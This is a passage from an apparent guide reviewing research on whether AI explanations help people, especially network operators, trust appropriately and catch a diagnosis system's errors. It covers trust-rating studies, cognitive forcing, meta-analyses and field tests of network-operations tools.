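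A network tool could mislead operators in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose a diagnosis system has learned to pick the router with the oldest software as the cause of an incident, because routers with older software fail more often. These routers also tend to raise more alerts, so an explanation that cites alerts would match the system's choices on most nights and seem sensible to operators. Typical incidents would not reveal the mismatch, but an evaluator could discover it by testing incidents in which a router with old software raises few alerts and one with new software raises many.

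Letting people question the system may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same model, including how it treated different races and genders, and only one of the six trusted the model.

People seem harder to fool when they can judge the outputs themselves. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people mark 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then mark the same tweets again with a classifier's verdicts on display. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the verdicts. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had most influenced the verdict (a faithful explanation) or words picked at random. The 286 people whose answers counted then completed Körber's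 19-item trust questionnaire, with these average scores out of 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The system's accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. In the nutrition and bail experiments, by contrast, participants had little or no way to check whether the system was right. Evaluators should therefore be most suspicious of high trust ratings from operators who have not yet seen how the system's decisions turned out.

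But people's trust ratings for the best classifier did not match their behaviour. When their first answer was right and the classifier's was wrong, people switched to the classifier's answer 6 per cent of the time without explanations and 36 per cent of the time with faithful ones. Yet people given faithful explanations reported less trust, so their lower ratings were not a sign of caution. The classifier made so few errors that each person had at most about one opportunity to make this kind of switch, and Papenmeier and colleagues call for further validation of their behavioural measure.

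Ratings of specific qualities can be misleading too. The experimenters made the worst classifier by training a copy of the best one on reversed labels, so it almost always gave the opposite answer and was just as predictable. Yet without explanations, people rated its predictability at 2.1 out of 5 and the best classifier's at 3.2. They were probably rating their general impression of each classifier's quality. If operators rate a diagnosis system as more predictable after seeing explanations, an evaluator can check this by asking them to predict a few of its decisions.

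Explanations can also make people underrate a system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A sound diagnosis system with clumsy explanations could lose trust in the same way.

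### Helpful displays that people do not prefer

Operators immediately notice the effort of checking a recommendation, but they may never learn about an error they missed. They can therefore rate a display that makes them think lower than one that lets errors through.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* using cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Their 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75 per cent of the time.

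Two simple displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing displays withheld the suggestion and explanation until people asked for them, made their own first choice, or waited 30 seconds. The table compares the two kinds of display. Its first three rows concern the choice of which ingredient to remove, and the ratings are out of 5.

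| | Simple displays | Forcing displays |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing displays reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. People with no AI help answered 49 per cent of the same questions correctly. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people with forcing displays also accepted slightly less of the AI's correct advice.

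The average ratings support only a mild version of the trade-off the researchers describe, in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that worked best. People rated the forcing displays as significantly more complex than the other displays, but found the task equally difficult with both. The differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could have been due to chance.

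People who reported more trust in the system, or a stronger wish to use it, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. When choosing which ingredient to remove, people with more trust also tended to accept more of the AI's wrong suggestions, but trust had no significant relationship with accepting right ones.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in work with generative AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether its draft was ready. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, but people found the "what if" exercise more helpful.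 Dislike of effort therefore cannot be the whole reason people prefer less effective designs, and they may be poor judges of what helped them.

To avoid being misled by trust ratings, a centre can ask about effort, ease of use and trust separately, and not let operators choose a display on first impressions. After the test, the experimenter could show each operator how many errors they caught and how many good recommendations they rejected with each display, then ask again which display they would want on a night shift. Operators who still dislike the more effective display may have found a real problem with it, such as a delay that would be intolerable during an outage.

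### Weak links between ratings and behaviour

Even honest and well-informed ratings may not predict what operators do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. On average, the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A centre that judged an improved diagnosis tool by its trust ratings would therefore tend to overestimate how much more operators would depend on it.

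One reason trust ratings mislead is that some circumstances push trust and dependence in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can make people depend more on automation because they doubt their own ability, but trust it less because it makes more errors. An administrator facing five failing routers at once might follow the system's advice for lack of time while trusting it less with every mistake. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists trust as only one influence on dependence when automation is always present, alongside the automation's accuracy, task difficulty and the person's experience with the automation.

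*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports that neither US Army aviators' trust ratings nor their general tendency to trust automation, measured by questionnaire, predicted how long they used it. Seventeen aviators each completed four five-minute trials in which they handled four simulated flight tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, and they filled in the 12-item trust scale after each trial.

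The task affected the aviators' use of automation much more than trust did. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was high. With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. The difference in reliability did not affect use either, perhaps because five minutes was too short for the aviators to notice it.

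*Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security* (Cain, 2016) reports an older experiment, closer to network operations, in which 101 psychology students looked for attacks with a simulated intrusion detection system, software that flags suspicious network activity. Students with a 97.25 per cent reliable system made about 188 clicks to inspect log entries, while those with a 60 per cent reliable system made about 397. Trust scores did not predict how much either group checked. The scores also seemed to be the wrong way round, averaging 14.3 for the more reliable system and 18.8 for the less reliable one.

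Cain suggests that trust takes time to form, and that the students may not have understood whether the "system" in the questionnaire meant the detection software or the logs. A simpler explanation may be that the scores measured distrust. They ranged from 5 to 35, but 12 items rated from 1 to 7 would total at least 12. Five items would give a range of 5 to 35, and five of the items on this scale measure distrust. If the scores were totals of those five items, the students distrusted the better system less, as one would expect. Either way, one can learn almost nothing from the ratings about who checked the logs.

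Before interpreting a surprising result, an evaluator should confirm that the scores fall within the possible range and ask a few participants what they thought they were rating. The evaluator can then use the regression described earlier to test whether each operator's ratings predict that operator's own decisions. If they do not, the evaluator should not use a change in average trust to forecast how often operators will intervene.

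### When trust ought to fall

A good explanation of a bad system should reduce people's trust in that system. Miller (2022) argues in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that most studies treat increased trust as a success without establishing whether participants should trust the system.

In the bail experiment, people trusted the model least when the explanation disclosed that it used race and gender. By the usual standard, that was the worst of the three explanations, but it was the only one that left people with roughly the opinion they would have formed from the facts.

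However, a fall in trust does not prove that explanations help people correct the system. In the tweet experiment, random highlighting reduced trust in the 76 per cent accurate classifier, although its accuracy had not changed. People might reasonably have objected to nonsensical explanations, but these contained no information about which verdicts were wrong.

Miller therefore recommends testing explanations on systems that are known to differ in quality. A centre could compare its normal diagnosis system with a version that uses an out-of-date map of the network. Suppose operators without explanations rate their trust in the normal system at 70 out of 100 and in the degraded one at 66, while operators with explanations rate them at 72 and 44. Explanations lower average trust from 68 to 58, but they have worked, because they help operators tell the two systems apart.

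The test can also let operators act on their opinions. Miller describes a design in which participants gain experience with two systems and their explanations, then choose which system will handle each new task before seeing its answer. If an explanation helps, people should choose the better system more often. This measures how well people judge a system as a whole, so it suits a decision about which tool to adopt. A centre would still need seeded errors to learn whether operators catch individual mistakes.

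### Why ratings are still worth collecting

Trust is still relevant to behaviour. In Muir and Moray's experiments (1996), people who could run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or leave it to automation used the automation more when they trusted it more. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) report in *Understanding Is Key* that research with such simulations typically finds that people use automation only as far as they trust it.

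This can be consistent with the low correlations Patton and Wickens found. Their average compares different people, and a given operator could still use a system more in the weeks when they trust it more. The link between trust and use may also be stronger in simulated plants because people there can freely choose manual control, while an overloaded administrator may not have that option.

Balfe and colleagues also studied the relationship at work, watching 21 experienced railway signallers at four UK control centres for 90 minutes at a time and noting every five seconds what each was doing. An automated system set the routes for trains, and signallers could override it by setting routes themselves. The signallers spent an average of 9 per cent of their time intervening. Individuals ranged from 1 to 19 per cent, even though those at the same desk faced nearly identical traffic. Afterwards,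 the signallers rated 19 statements about the system.

Signallers who intervened little agreed more than those who intervened often with "I trust ARS" (the automated system) and with statements that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence. In laboratory studies, competence and reliability usually matter most, but every signaller agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, so differences of opinion about its performance could explain little of their behaviour.

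The study was small, comparing eight signallers with five. The researchers tested the 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour, so about three results would be expected to appear significant by chance, and nine were significant. They also did not record whether each intervention was right, so the signallers who trusted the system and left it alone may have been well calibrated or complacent. Those who spent more time away from signalling tasks were more likely to find the system easy to understand, and to assume it was correct when they were unsure of a decision. An explanation that makes operators feel they understand the system could therefore also make them watch it less closely.

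Trust ratings can give early warning of disuse. Test participants usually have to work with the system, but administrators on a real shift can close the window or ignore its advice. If an explanation helps people catch more errors but their trust declines from week to week, the improvement may disappear once they can choose whether to use the system. Miller defends questionnaires on similar grounds, arguing that nobody would want an explanation that increases reliance on a system its users say they do not trust.

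Ratings can also help explain a change in behaviour. If operators start rejecting more recommendations, they may have lost faith in the system, gained confidence in themselves, or come to doubt one kind of diagnosis. Each cause calls for a different response, but the behaviour alone does not show which applies. The signallers, for example, strongly disagreed that their system worked well during disruption. A designer could act on that answer, but an average trust score would have hidden it. Researchers who measure behaviour seem to agree that attitudes are worth recording, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also collected subjective measures.

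### Reading trust and intervention together

Evaluators should judge an explanation by what operators do, then use trust ratings to interpret the result. In the table below, "better" means that operators correct more wrong decisions, and that any extra needless interventions don't outweigh this gain. "Worse" means that they correct fewer, or that extra needless interventions outweigh the gain. If the data cannot show whether corrections or needless interventions rose or fell, the evaluator needs more data before using the table.

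| Trust | Intervention | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Better | The explanation helps operators judge decisions, and they value it. | Test it on a degraded version of the system, where trust should fall. Then check that the benefit lasts when errors are rare. |
| Up | Worse | The explanation reassures or persuades operators without helping them judge. | Do not deploy it. Find the wrong decisions it made more convincing, and compare it with an uninformative explanation. |
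| Down | Better | The explanation exposes real weaknesses, or makes operators do useful but unwelcome work. | Keep it for now. Use effort ratings and interviews to find out which, fix what you can, and watch for disuse. |
| Down | Worse | The explanation confuses operators, or makes them suspicious of good and bad decisions alike. | Withdraw it. Check whether missed failures, needless interventions or slow repairs caused the decline before redesigning it. |

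## When explanations improve decisions and when they do not

Experiments in medicine, industry, law and everyday tasks have found that explanations change performance very little on average, though some have helped a great deal. These results give an evaluator a rough idea of how much change to expect, and comparing the successes with the failures suggests which kinds of explanation are worth testing.

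### The average effect

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because experiments measure performance differently, researchers often convert each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With a g of 0.5, the average person in the better group outperforms about 69 per cent of the people in the other group.

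Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

The result depended more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to identify birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the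 AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A network centre should therefore find out how its operators compare with the diagnosis tool before expecting an explanation to help them correct it.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments on generative AI and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. The explanations may not have caused the difference, because the experiments also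 differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

A more informative comparison is between people who saw explanations and people in the same experiment who saw only the AI's output. Haag (2026) made this comparison for 33 studies of classification tasks in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" means explainable AI). AI with explanations improved accuracy considerably over no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly over AI without explanations (g = 0.09). Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's recommendations.

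Even 0.09 may be too high, because explanations seemed to help more in the studies with the weakest methods (g = 0.28) than in those with the soundest, where the effect was 0.05 and indistinguishable from zero. Haag also compared explanations that listed the factors behind an output, showed similar cases, or described what would have changed the output, and found no type significantly better than the others.

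A network centre could not detect an average effect this small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a g of 0.09, an experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each. Testing each operator both with and without explanations reduces that number, but a test with a few dozen operators can realistically detect an explanation's effect only if it is much larger than average. If the test finds no difference, the explanation may still have a small effect.

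### When explanations increase agreement

An average effect near zero can hide effects that cancel out, as Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experiment with more than 1,500 people. The tasks were the law-school admission questions described earlier and judging whether product reviews were positive or negative. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw reasons for that answer, or for the AI's two most likely answers.

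People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but no form of explanation was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so they raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. An evaluator who has a usable confidence score should therefore include it in the comparison condition. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit explanations with an improvement that the score alone could have produced.

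Explanations can also fail to protect experts from a flawed system. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 US hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They saw predictions from a standard AI model on some cases and from a deliberately biased one on others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

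Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. The biased model's heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have alerted clinicians to the problem but mostly did not.

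Language models can write a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions plus neutral or deliberately persuasive explanations. Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 outperformed the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. This analysis was exploratory, but the experiment's other results also provided no evidence that persuasive explanations improved decisions.

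Another recent idea is to split the advice by source of evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the used-car experiment described earlier, tested this with separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. When the verdicts agreed, showing them lowered the rate at which people rejected wrong recommendations from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. The researchers had expected conflicting verdicts to serve as a warning, but showing them made almost no difference (46.2 against 46.7 per cent).

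People had no good reason to find the agreement reassuring. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, and both verdicts came from the same language model. A network tool could mislead operators in a similar way by giving one verdict from the alerts and another from the traffic data. If both name B3, they seem to confirm each other independently, even if both are wrong because they rely on the same out-of-date map of the network. Separate verdicts might work better if conflicts between them predicted errors and operators knew it, but this experiment did not test that.

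Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations might make people accept an AI's advice too readily. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer and could revise it after seeing advice from an AI that was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they had fewer right answers after seeing the advice.

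People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with stronger views of either kind switched to wrong answers more often. But among people who saw the AI as similarly competent and responsible, those who found it more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. This suggests that transparency can help people scrutinise advice but can also give them reasons not to.

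The evidence for that mechanism is only suggestive, because Matschak and colleagues controlled who saw explanations but not who trusted the AI or held it responsible. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

### Factory workers and radiologists

One of the clearest successes comes from a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 Siemens workers each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing components. All of them saw the AI's quality score for each product and a picture of a faultless one for comparison. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the defect might be.

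Workers with heat maps rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions and accepted more of its right ones. Nearly three-quarters of them were more accurate than the AI alone. They spent about five seconds on each image, no longer than the other workers. The gain in accuracy was about one standard deviation, more than ten times the average effect Haag found.

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, weighting images with and without lesions equally. The radiologists with heat maps rejected a smaller share of the AI's wrong predictions than those without, but they were more accurate overall because they overruled far fewer of its correct predictions. Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the lesions.

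The table compares these results with those for used cars. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are approximate because they are calculated from average rates, not individual decisions. In each cell, the first figure is without the added information and the second is with it.

| Added information | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% | 2.6 → 4.1 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
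| Heat maps, radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.20 → 0.45 |
| Written explanations, used cars | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.39 → 0.49 |
| Separate verdicts, used cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.36 → 0.51 |

Only the factory workers became much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In the other three rows, people mainly became more reluctant to overrule the AI, which would be little help to an operator responsible for catching its errors. Senoner and colleagues count both of their experiments as successes. Both succeeded on overall accuracy, but only the factory experiment succeeded on how many wrong decisions people corrected.

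### Whether people can check the answer

The factory workers and radiologists probably got different results because the workers could check the AI more easily. A worker can compare the spot the heat map highlights with the picture of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether a shadow in the highlighted area is a lesion.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. Checking the answer must also take less effort than doing the task from scratch.

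Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) directly tested the role of effort in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some people also saw its suggested path. No open path leads to a wrong exit, so people could find a mistake by the AI by tracing its path, without solving the maze themselves.

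The explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, because tracing a path took much less work than finding one, but not in easy mazes, which people could quickly solve themselves. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and people over-relied less when they could earn more for a correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than simply deferring to machines.

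Suppose a network operator uses a system that is wrong one time in ten, each error the operator misses adds 30 minutes of outage, and a check always reveals an error. Checking then prevents an average of three minutes of outage per recommendation. If a check takes five minutes, during which customers have no service, the operator would do better to accept every recommendation. If an explanation cuts the check to 30 seconds, checking is clearly worthwhile. But if the system is wrong only one time in fifty, checking prevents an average of 36 seconds of outage, and even a 30-second check is barely worth making.

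An operator deciding whether to isolate B3 might find "Traffic that avoids B3 arrives intact", with a link to the trace, more useful than "B3 has raised many alerts", which gives them little to check. If B2 is the real fault, the trace will show packets going missing even when they avoid B3, and the operator will know within seconds that the recommendation is wrong.

Several other results fit this account. People can read a short product review almost as quickly as an explanation of it, and checking an argument about a law-school admission question takes much the same reasoning as answering the question. The written explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no new evidence about the car. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, seeing how a model worked made people less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they studied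 the model instead of the case.

The court assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested also fits this pattern. It linked each passage it quoted to the original document, so students could check a fact without searching dozens of pages. Students with the assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed, 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address, and 47 per cent fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was in time. These questions all required searching the evidence. When students only had to compare the sum requested with the sum in the original complaint, errors fell by 5 per cent. Students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but no group used the assistant without quotations, so the role of checking is uncertain.

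Other results are harder to reconcile with the account. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions, although nobody can confirm from a text alone that its writer is lying. The explanations presumably helped by drawing attention to signs of deception that people would otherwise have missed. The paper also found that the explanations in Bansal's review task gave people almost no useful information beyond the AI's answer. These results suggest that an explanation helps if it supplies relevant information that people lack or are not using, even if they cannot check the answer.

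Another difficulty is that heat maps made the radiologists more accurate without helping them catch errors. Perhaps heat maps are more useful for confirming right answers than for refuting wrong ones. A heat map shows the radiologist where to look when the AI has found a real lesion, but if the AI has missed one, as it did in 28.6 per cent of the images with lesions, the map may not indicate where it is. Similarly, an explanation of why the system chose B3 could leave out B2.

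The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could have seen at a glance from the heat maps that the biased model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but the heat maps did not clearly protect them from its errors. Fok and Weld could reply that spotting a bad reason is not the same as verifying a diagnosis, since an AI can be right for the wrong reasons. That is a fair reply, but it lets their account fit almost any failure after the fact, because one can nearly always say that an unhelpful explanation did not make the answer easy enough to verify.

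To avoid this problem, an evaluator can run a pilot to measure how difficult the recommendations are to check. A few operators could check a set of them with and without the explanation, while the experimenter records how long they take and how often they reach the right conclusion. If the explanation makes checking neither faster nor more accurate, then on this account it will not help operators catch errors. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends another kind of pilot, in which people first work without explanations so that designers can see what information they fail to use and choose explanations that supply it.

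### Learning from outcomes

People may also need to find out whether they were right before they can use explanations well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

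When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), though that estimate rests on only 24 comparisons and is compatible with no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that feedback lets people learn in which cases the AI is reliable, and that explanations give them something to learn from. For example, an operator might learn that diagnoses based only on alert counts are often wrong when neighbouring routers share the same symptoms.

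No experiment in the set varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The pattern is still a reason to be cautious about experiments that conceal outcomes, including the used-car experiment and the one by Matschak and colleagues. Network operators usually find out whether packet loss stopped after a repair. An emulated network can show them this in every condition, whereas a test in which they only accept or reject recommendations may underestimate what explanations could do after several weeks of use.

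### Air traffic controllers

All the earlier experiments in this section measured whether people made better decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how 21 people responded to explanations. Eleven were experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and ten were students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed course change, while the other used a heat map to show which alternative routes would be safe and which would bring aircraft too close together.

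The heat map reduced mental workload, as estimated from recordings of brain activity, and made participants slightly more willing to use the tool. It did not significantly change their ratings of how the tool would affect their work. In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the simpler display and worried that the heat map could clutter the screen and hide important information. Both the controllers and the students thought detailed explanations were better suited to training and planning than to live traffic.

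The researchers collected questionnaires, interviews and brain recordings, but did not measure whether controllers accepted good solutions and rejected bad ones. The heat map is still promising to test in this way, because it shows the consequences of other routes, which controllers can use to check the proposed one. A follow-up study could include unsafe or needlessly long solutions and count how many of them controllers correct with each display.

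## Studies of network administrators and security analysts

Several teams have tested AI tools with network administrators and security analysts, some during live incidents. Most recorded what people thought of a tool, whether they would follow it, or how fast they worked, but didn't measure whether they corrected its mistakes. The air traffic study has much the same gap.

Some of this evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts review alerts from software that looks for attacks and decide which are real. Like network administrators, they handle many alerts under time pressure. But analysts are often finished once they classify an alert correctly, while administrators still have to repair the fault.

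### Opinions and intentions

In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) gave a chatbot to 105 engineers building and running ShowNet, a temporary network of about 700 devices at a trade exhibition in Tokyo. For two weeks in 2025, the engineers could ask it to search design documents, read trouble tickets, and run commands on routers and switches to check their state. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model. The researchers switched off its ability to change a device's configuration, so people had to make every change themselves.

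Engineers could mark any of the chatbot's 4,007 responses as helpful or faulty, but they rated only 389 (9.7 per cent). Of these, they marked 265 (68.1 per cent) as helpful and 124 as faulty. The true share of helpful responses could range from 7 per cent, if every unrated response was faulty, to 97 per cent, if every one was helpful. Neither extreme is plausible, but voluntary ratings do little to narrow the range because people may be more likely to rate responses that delighted or annoyed them. Asking engineers to rate a random sample would have given a more reliable estimate.

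Nakamura and Eguchi note that 68.1 per cent is close to the roughly 70 per cent that language models were scoring on tests of programming and tool use, and suggest that their result fits this trend. The match may well be a coincidence, because those tests check every answer against a known standard, while an engineer can call a diagnosis helpful before discovering that it is wrong.

The ratings also varied with who gave them. Members of the network operations centre, who had designed the network, rated 71.2 per cent of responses positively, and junior engineers 69.8 per cent. Specialists from the equipment makers rated only 43.8 per cent positively, although this is just 14 ratings out of 32. The researchers had explained the chatbot to the other two groups but had given the specialists only some slides. They think the specialists therefore asked for things it could not know, such as which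 product a particular device name referred to. The specialists may also have known their own products well enough to notice errors that other people missed.

Junior engineers started 506 of the 815 conversations. One of them spent 42 exchanges setting up a single switch, asking the chatbot about each command. People who are still learning a technology struggle to judge answers about it, so their ratings are weak evidence that the answers were correct. The study also had no comparison group, so a centre can learn from it how engineers use such a chatbot, but not whether explanations, or even the chatbot itself, improved their decisions.

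A much smaller experiment did compare two displays. In *Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems*, Soroko, Savino and colleagues (2023) showed 12 system administrators slides of an imaginary AI firewall. The administrators had an average of 11.6 years' experience, but ten had never used an AI-based system of this kind. In the scenario, the firewall had detected a new connection between a web server and an unknown device and recommended continuing to allow the connection.

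Each administrator saw the scenario twice. Both versions explained why the firewall made its recommendation. One also showed how three fictional colleagues had responded to the same recommendation, with the date and reasons for each response.

| | Firewall's reasons only | Colleagues' decisions added |
|---|---|---|
| Would follow the recommendation | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Trusted the output | 6 | 7 |
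| Did not trust the output | 3 | 5 |
| Were not sure | 3 | 0 |
| Median confidence in their own decision (1–5) | 3.5 | 4 |

Without the colleagues' comments, at least three of the six administrators who trusted the firewall would still have overruled it. This may be because, as most said in their interviews, they would rather block a connection than risk an intrusion when in doubt. Adding the comments persuaded four more administrators to follow the recommendation but only one more to trust it, so asking only about trust would have missed most of the change.

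The increase in confidence and the changes in 4 of the 11 items on a separate trust questionnaire were statistically significant. The evidence for the shift from three followers to seven is weaker. Even if everyone who changed their mind did so in the same direction, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight.

The study also cannot show whether the shift was an improvement, because the scenario had no right answer. Soroko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider whether the firewall's suggestion was accurate, and that their participants faced no time pressure. The administrators disagreed about the likely effect of the comments. Some feared that their colleagues would copy an earlier decision without checking it, especially since allowing a connection is quicker than investigating it. But one said the comments had made him stop and think about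 a connection he would otherwise have allowed.

Network tools could easily create the same problem. If an operator sees that three colleagues isolated B3 the last time these alerts appeared, the recommendation to isolate B3 will look stronger, even if the earlier fault was different. The administrators asked for comments about the same device or address, with links to the original tickets and logs, which would let an operator check whether the earlier incident was similar. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could vary whether colleagues' past decisions are a good guide to the current incident, then count how often administrators follow them in each case.

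### Faster diagnosis

Alibaba tested its diagnosis tool, BiAn, on real incidents over ten months. While the on-call operators dealt with an incident, two "shadow" operators tried to diagnose it independently. One used BiAn's ranked suspects and explanations, and the other used a version of an older tool, RCACopilot, which names only the general category of the cause. Wang and colleagues compared how long each took to identify the cause and the faulty device.

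Operators using BiAn diagnosed faults 20.5 per cent faster on average than those working manually, and 55.2 per cent faster in high-risk incidents. These were real faults, so the comparison is more realistic than a laboratory experiment. Once operators knew the cause, they typically needed only about two more minutes to act, so faster diagnosis should also shorten outages.

Some of the difference may have come from the operators' roles. The manual diagnoses seem to have come from the operators on duty, who had other work to do. During the packet loss described at the start, for example, the on-call team notified affected departments and brought in more engineers while searching for the fault, according to the log. A shadow operator could concentrate on the diagnosis, and could commit to an answer sooner because nothing would break if it was wrong. Wang and colleagues matched operators by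 expertise as well as they could and had them take turns with both tools, but acknowledge that some individual differences may remain.

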